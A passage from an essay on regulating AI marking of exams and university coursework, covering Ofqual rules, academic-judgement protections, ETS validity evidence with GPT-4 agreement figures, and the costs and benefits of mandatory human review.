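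The definition is a weak reason by itself, since Ofqual could rewrite it. Ofqual's other reasons are that marking requires human judgement and that AI marks may be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain. Williamson connects these to Ofqual's general conditions, which require assessors to understand the criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. Marks must also take account of all the admissible evidence. An exam board can ensure that a model receives the whole answer, but can't tell from the mark whether the model used more than the first half. The board could test this by cutting answers short and checking whether the marks fall, but would have to do this for many kinds of question.

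Ofqual does not count computer marking as AI if human experts fix the marking scheme and the system can't adapt beyond it. A scanner can therefore mark a multiple-choice paper without a person reading the answers, because the experts exercised their judgement when they wrote the key.

It is less clear whether a model may mark first. Williamson writes in one passage that using AI as a "sole or primary marker" would break the current rules, but elsewhere she refers only to sole marking. She says regulators still have to decide how much human involvement is enough, which she calls a key question.

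Williamson does not treat the ban as permanent. She sees principled arguments for accepting AI marks in high-stakes exams with the right safeguards, but finds the evidence doesn't yet support a general case. Ofqual welcomes AI for quality assurance and for training markers. Its stated priorities are fairness to students, valid qualifications, security, public confidence and room for innovation. More accurate models would help with some of these but would not necessarily be easier to explain.

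Ofqual does not regulate degrees, so universities set their own rules. Guidance from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2025) bars AI from making marking decisions and from replacing second markers or moderators. That wording still seems to allow a model to mark alongside the usual human markers. City & Guilds, which awards vocational qualifications, allows assessors to use AI but holds them fully accountable for the marks they give.

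### Academic judgement

The Higher Education Act 2004 gives universities in England and Wales another reason to keep an academic in charge of grading. It prevents the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints, from considering matters of academic judgement. A student can complain that the university lost a page or broke its own rules, but not that an essay deserved 68 instead of 64.

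In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that AI marking could weaken this protection. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". The protection therefore depends on an expert having formed an opinion. The OIA can investigate whether one did, because that is a question of fact.

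Dickinson describes a case published in July 2025, in which an MBA student claimed AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over the result of an AI detection tool. A marker who had approved a model's draft could not truthfully give the same account. The marking software might also record how long the marker had the dissertation open.

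The argument is strongest for marks that no academic has read, and still fairly strong when a marker approves a model's suggestion. It is weak when the model is used as a second grader, because the instructor has formed a view before seeing the model's mark and decides whether to make any later change.

A university could reply that its academics exercised their judgement when they wrote the rubric, much as they do when they write the key to a multiple-choice exam. This argument might hold for a points-based rubric that determines the marks for nearly every answer in advance, but it would be much less convincing for an essay rubric that asks the marker to distinguish "good" from "excellent". The MBA case doesn't resolve this question, because the OIA accepted that a person had done the work.

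Losing this protection would be a problem for universities, but students might welcome it because they could then challenge marks that they currently have to accept.

### Evidence before a machine's scores count

Before they report machine scores, testing organisations expect evidence that the scoring system suits the exam. Checking individual marks doesn't provide that evidence. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, by researchers at ETS, builds on American testing standards to set out what the evidence should include.

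| Kind of evidence | What it should show | Examples for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal structure | Scores fit the skill the exam is meant to measure | Reasons for choosing the model and prompt; repeated scoring over time |
| Other measures | Scores relate sensibly to other sections and tests | Comparison with the same relationships for human scores |
| Response process | The scorer uses the rubric as intended | Expert review of the model's stated reasons and of unusual answers |
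| Content | The exam and scoring cover the skill and little else | Expert comments on scored answers at every level |
| Consequences | Using the scores has acceptable effects | Effects on teaching, admissions and students' anxiety, compared with human scoring |
| Fairness | Scores are equally sound for different groups | Human–machine gaps by group; information about the training data |

Scoring with a language model requires more supporting evidence than scoring with an older engine. An engine such as e-rater learns to predict human scores, so good evidence for the human scores also supports the engine's scores. That evidence doesn't support a prompted language model's scores unless researchers establish the link by comparing many of them with human scores.

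The ETS researchers tried their list on GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4 scored essays from three tests, and the table shows its agreement with human raters as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

| Test | Essays | GPT-4 and human | e-rater and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core | 357 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL | 246 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Experts judged GPT-4's stated reasons accurate for only 65% of the answers they reviewed. The researchers had not repeated the scoring at different times, and they had too few essays to compare groups of test takers. They concluded that GPT-4's scores should not count unless ETS combined them with e-rater's or human scores. The GPT-4 figures no longer matter much, but anyone testing a current model would have to repeat the scoring over time and collect enough essays to compare groups.

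One of their results shows why agreement with human raters is not enough to establish valid scoring. On 123 TOEFL essays with two human ratings, GPT-4's scores correlated with the second rater's at 0.79, while the two raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.70. The researchers would not treat this as proof, because it doesn't show that GPT-4 agreed for appropriate reasons. The higher correlation may also be partly due to chance, since GPT-4's correlation with the first rater was 0.61 over a larger set of 339 essays.

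Fairness is especially hard to check in a small course. Suppose 20 of 100 students are second-language writers, and the gaps between human and machine marks have a standard deviation of 6 marks. The difference between the two groups' average gaps has a margin of error of about 3 marks, so a bias of 2 marks could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 students and the same proportions, the margin falls to about two thirds of a mark.

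All this work costs money, and the ETS researchers warn that an off-the-shelf model may save less than people hope. Williamson expects AI marking to be most practical where similar candidates take the same kind of task every year, as in English-language tests. A department that writes a new essay question for 60 students each spring could never collect the full set of evidence, so it has good reason to keep the instructor's mark as the official one.

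### Reasons for oversight beyond accuracy

Accountability is one reason to involve people even if a model passed all these tests. In England's national exams, the examiner and the exam board take responsibility for a mark and can correct it. A model can do neither, so a student with a complaint needs a person who accepts responsibility for the result.

A student who appeals wants someone to consider the answer afresh, and running the same model again would rarely do that. When OpRaise had Gemini mark the same essays again, 99% of the marks were unchanged, so an appeal re-marked by Gemini would almost always fail, even if the original mark was wrong.

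Students also need an explanation they can challenge. A model readily gives reasons for a mark, but as Williamson notes, those reasons may not match the process that produced it. A human marker can also invent reasons afterwards, but the student can question the marker, who can concede that the reasons don't support the mark.

Williamson also writes that students currently expect an expert who understands their work to judge it. Changes to such arrangements can provoke strong reactions, as they did in England when exam grading changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. She asks whether students would write differently if they knew no person would read their answers. Marking also helps teachers, because those who work as examiners take what they learn back to their classrooms.

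The staff and students in OpRaise's focus groups described assessment as part of a "social contract" between them. Students wanted their teachers to see and value their work, and staff said reading it informed their teaching. One student asked of AI, "If both the students and the teachers are using it, then like ..." Participants accepted and sometimes welcomed variation between human markers, but they were less willing to accept it from AI. None of the groups OpRaise consulted endorsed AI as a sole marker.

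In the same project, participants found it difficult to tell human feedback from AI feedback of the same length, so they can't have valued human feedback only for its wording. Its value to them may depend on knowing that a teacher has read the work. If so, a university that secretly used AI would be deceiving students about something they care about.

Focus groups can't show how common these views are, and the survey evidence is hard to interpret. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) cites studies in South Africa and South Korea that found that many students distrust AI grading. Dickinson also reports strong opposition in surveys but gives such results little weight because the questions often don't specify the kind of marking or whether a person takes part. Students might answer quite differently if asked about an AI second grader that could catch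 an instructor's mistake.

### The case against a compulsory human

Some critics think these arguments rest on too favourable a view of human markers, who often disagree with one another and even with their own earlier marks. Williamson discusses a version of this objection by the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues, who argue that human decisions are also opaque, so demanding full transparency from AI sets an unrealistically high standard.

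Jocelyn Maclure, another philosopher she cites, replies that this compares a machine with an isolated person. Institutions use procedures to limit the effects of individual bias and error on important human decisions. An exam board, for instance, trains its markers, checks them with pre-marked answers and hears appeals. The reply is good for national exams but weaker for a university course in which one lecturer marks everything and a colleague briefly checks a sample. It also doesn't rule out AI marking, since an exam board could check a model with pre-marked answers too.

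A more practical objection to requiring human review is the time and money it takes. Copeland, who is himself wary of AI marking, calculates that an instructor who marks 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words on each reads and writes 85,000 words in total. If the law made a person repeat all of that after the model, nobody would save any time. Money spent on approving marks also can't be spent on teaching, which some students might value more.

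A compulsory reviewer can even make the marks worse. Let $p$ be the share of machine marks that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of right marks that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of wrong marks only if

$$p>\frac{f}{c+f}$$

If every objection from the reviewers of teaching videos led to a changed mark, and every change to a wrong mark made it right, the reviewers would correct 44% of the machine's wrong marks ($c = 0.44$) and spoil 10% of its right ones ($f = 0.10$). Review would then help only if more than about 19% of the machine's marks were wrong. If 5% were wrong, review would raise the error rate to 12%. This assumption is pessimistic, because a reviewer who objects may look again and leave the mark alone. If reviewers still corrected 44% of the wrong marks but spoiled only 1% of the right ones, review would help whenever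 more than about 2% were wrong.

The objection is therefore strong against having someone hurriedly approve every mark from an accurate model. It is weaker against sending reviewers the answers whose marks are most likely to be wrong, because $p is higher there and reviewers have more time for each answer. The UK safeguards suggest that the remaining answers could be handled with less work, by having a person re-mark an answer when a student asks. But students can use that right only if they know a model marked their work, and they may not realise there is anything to contest if no one has ever explained their marks.
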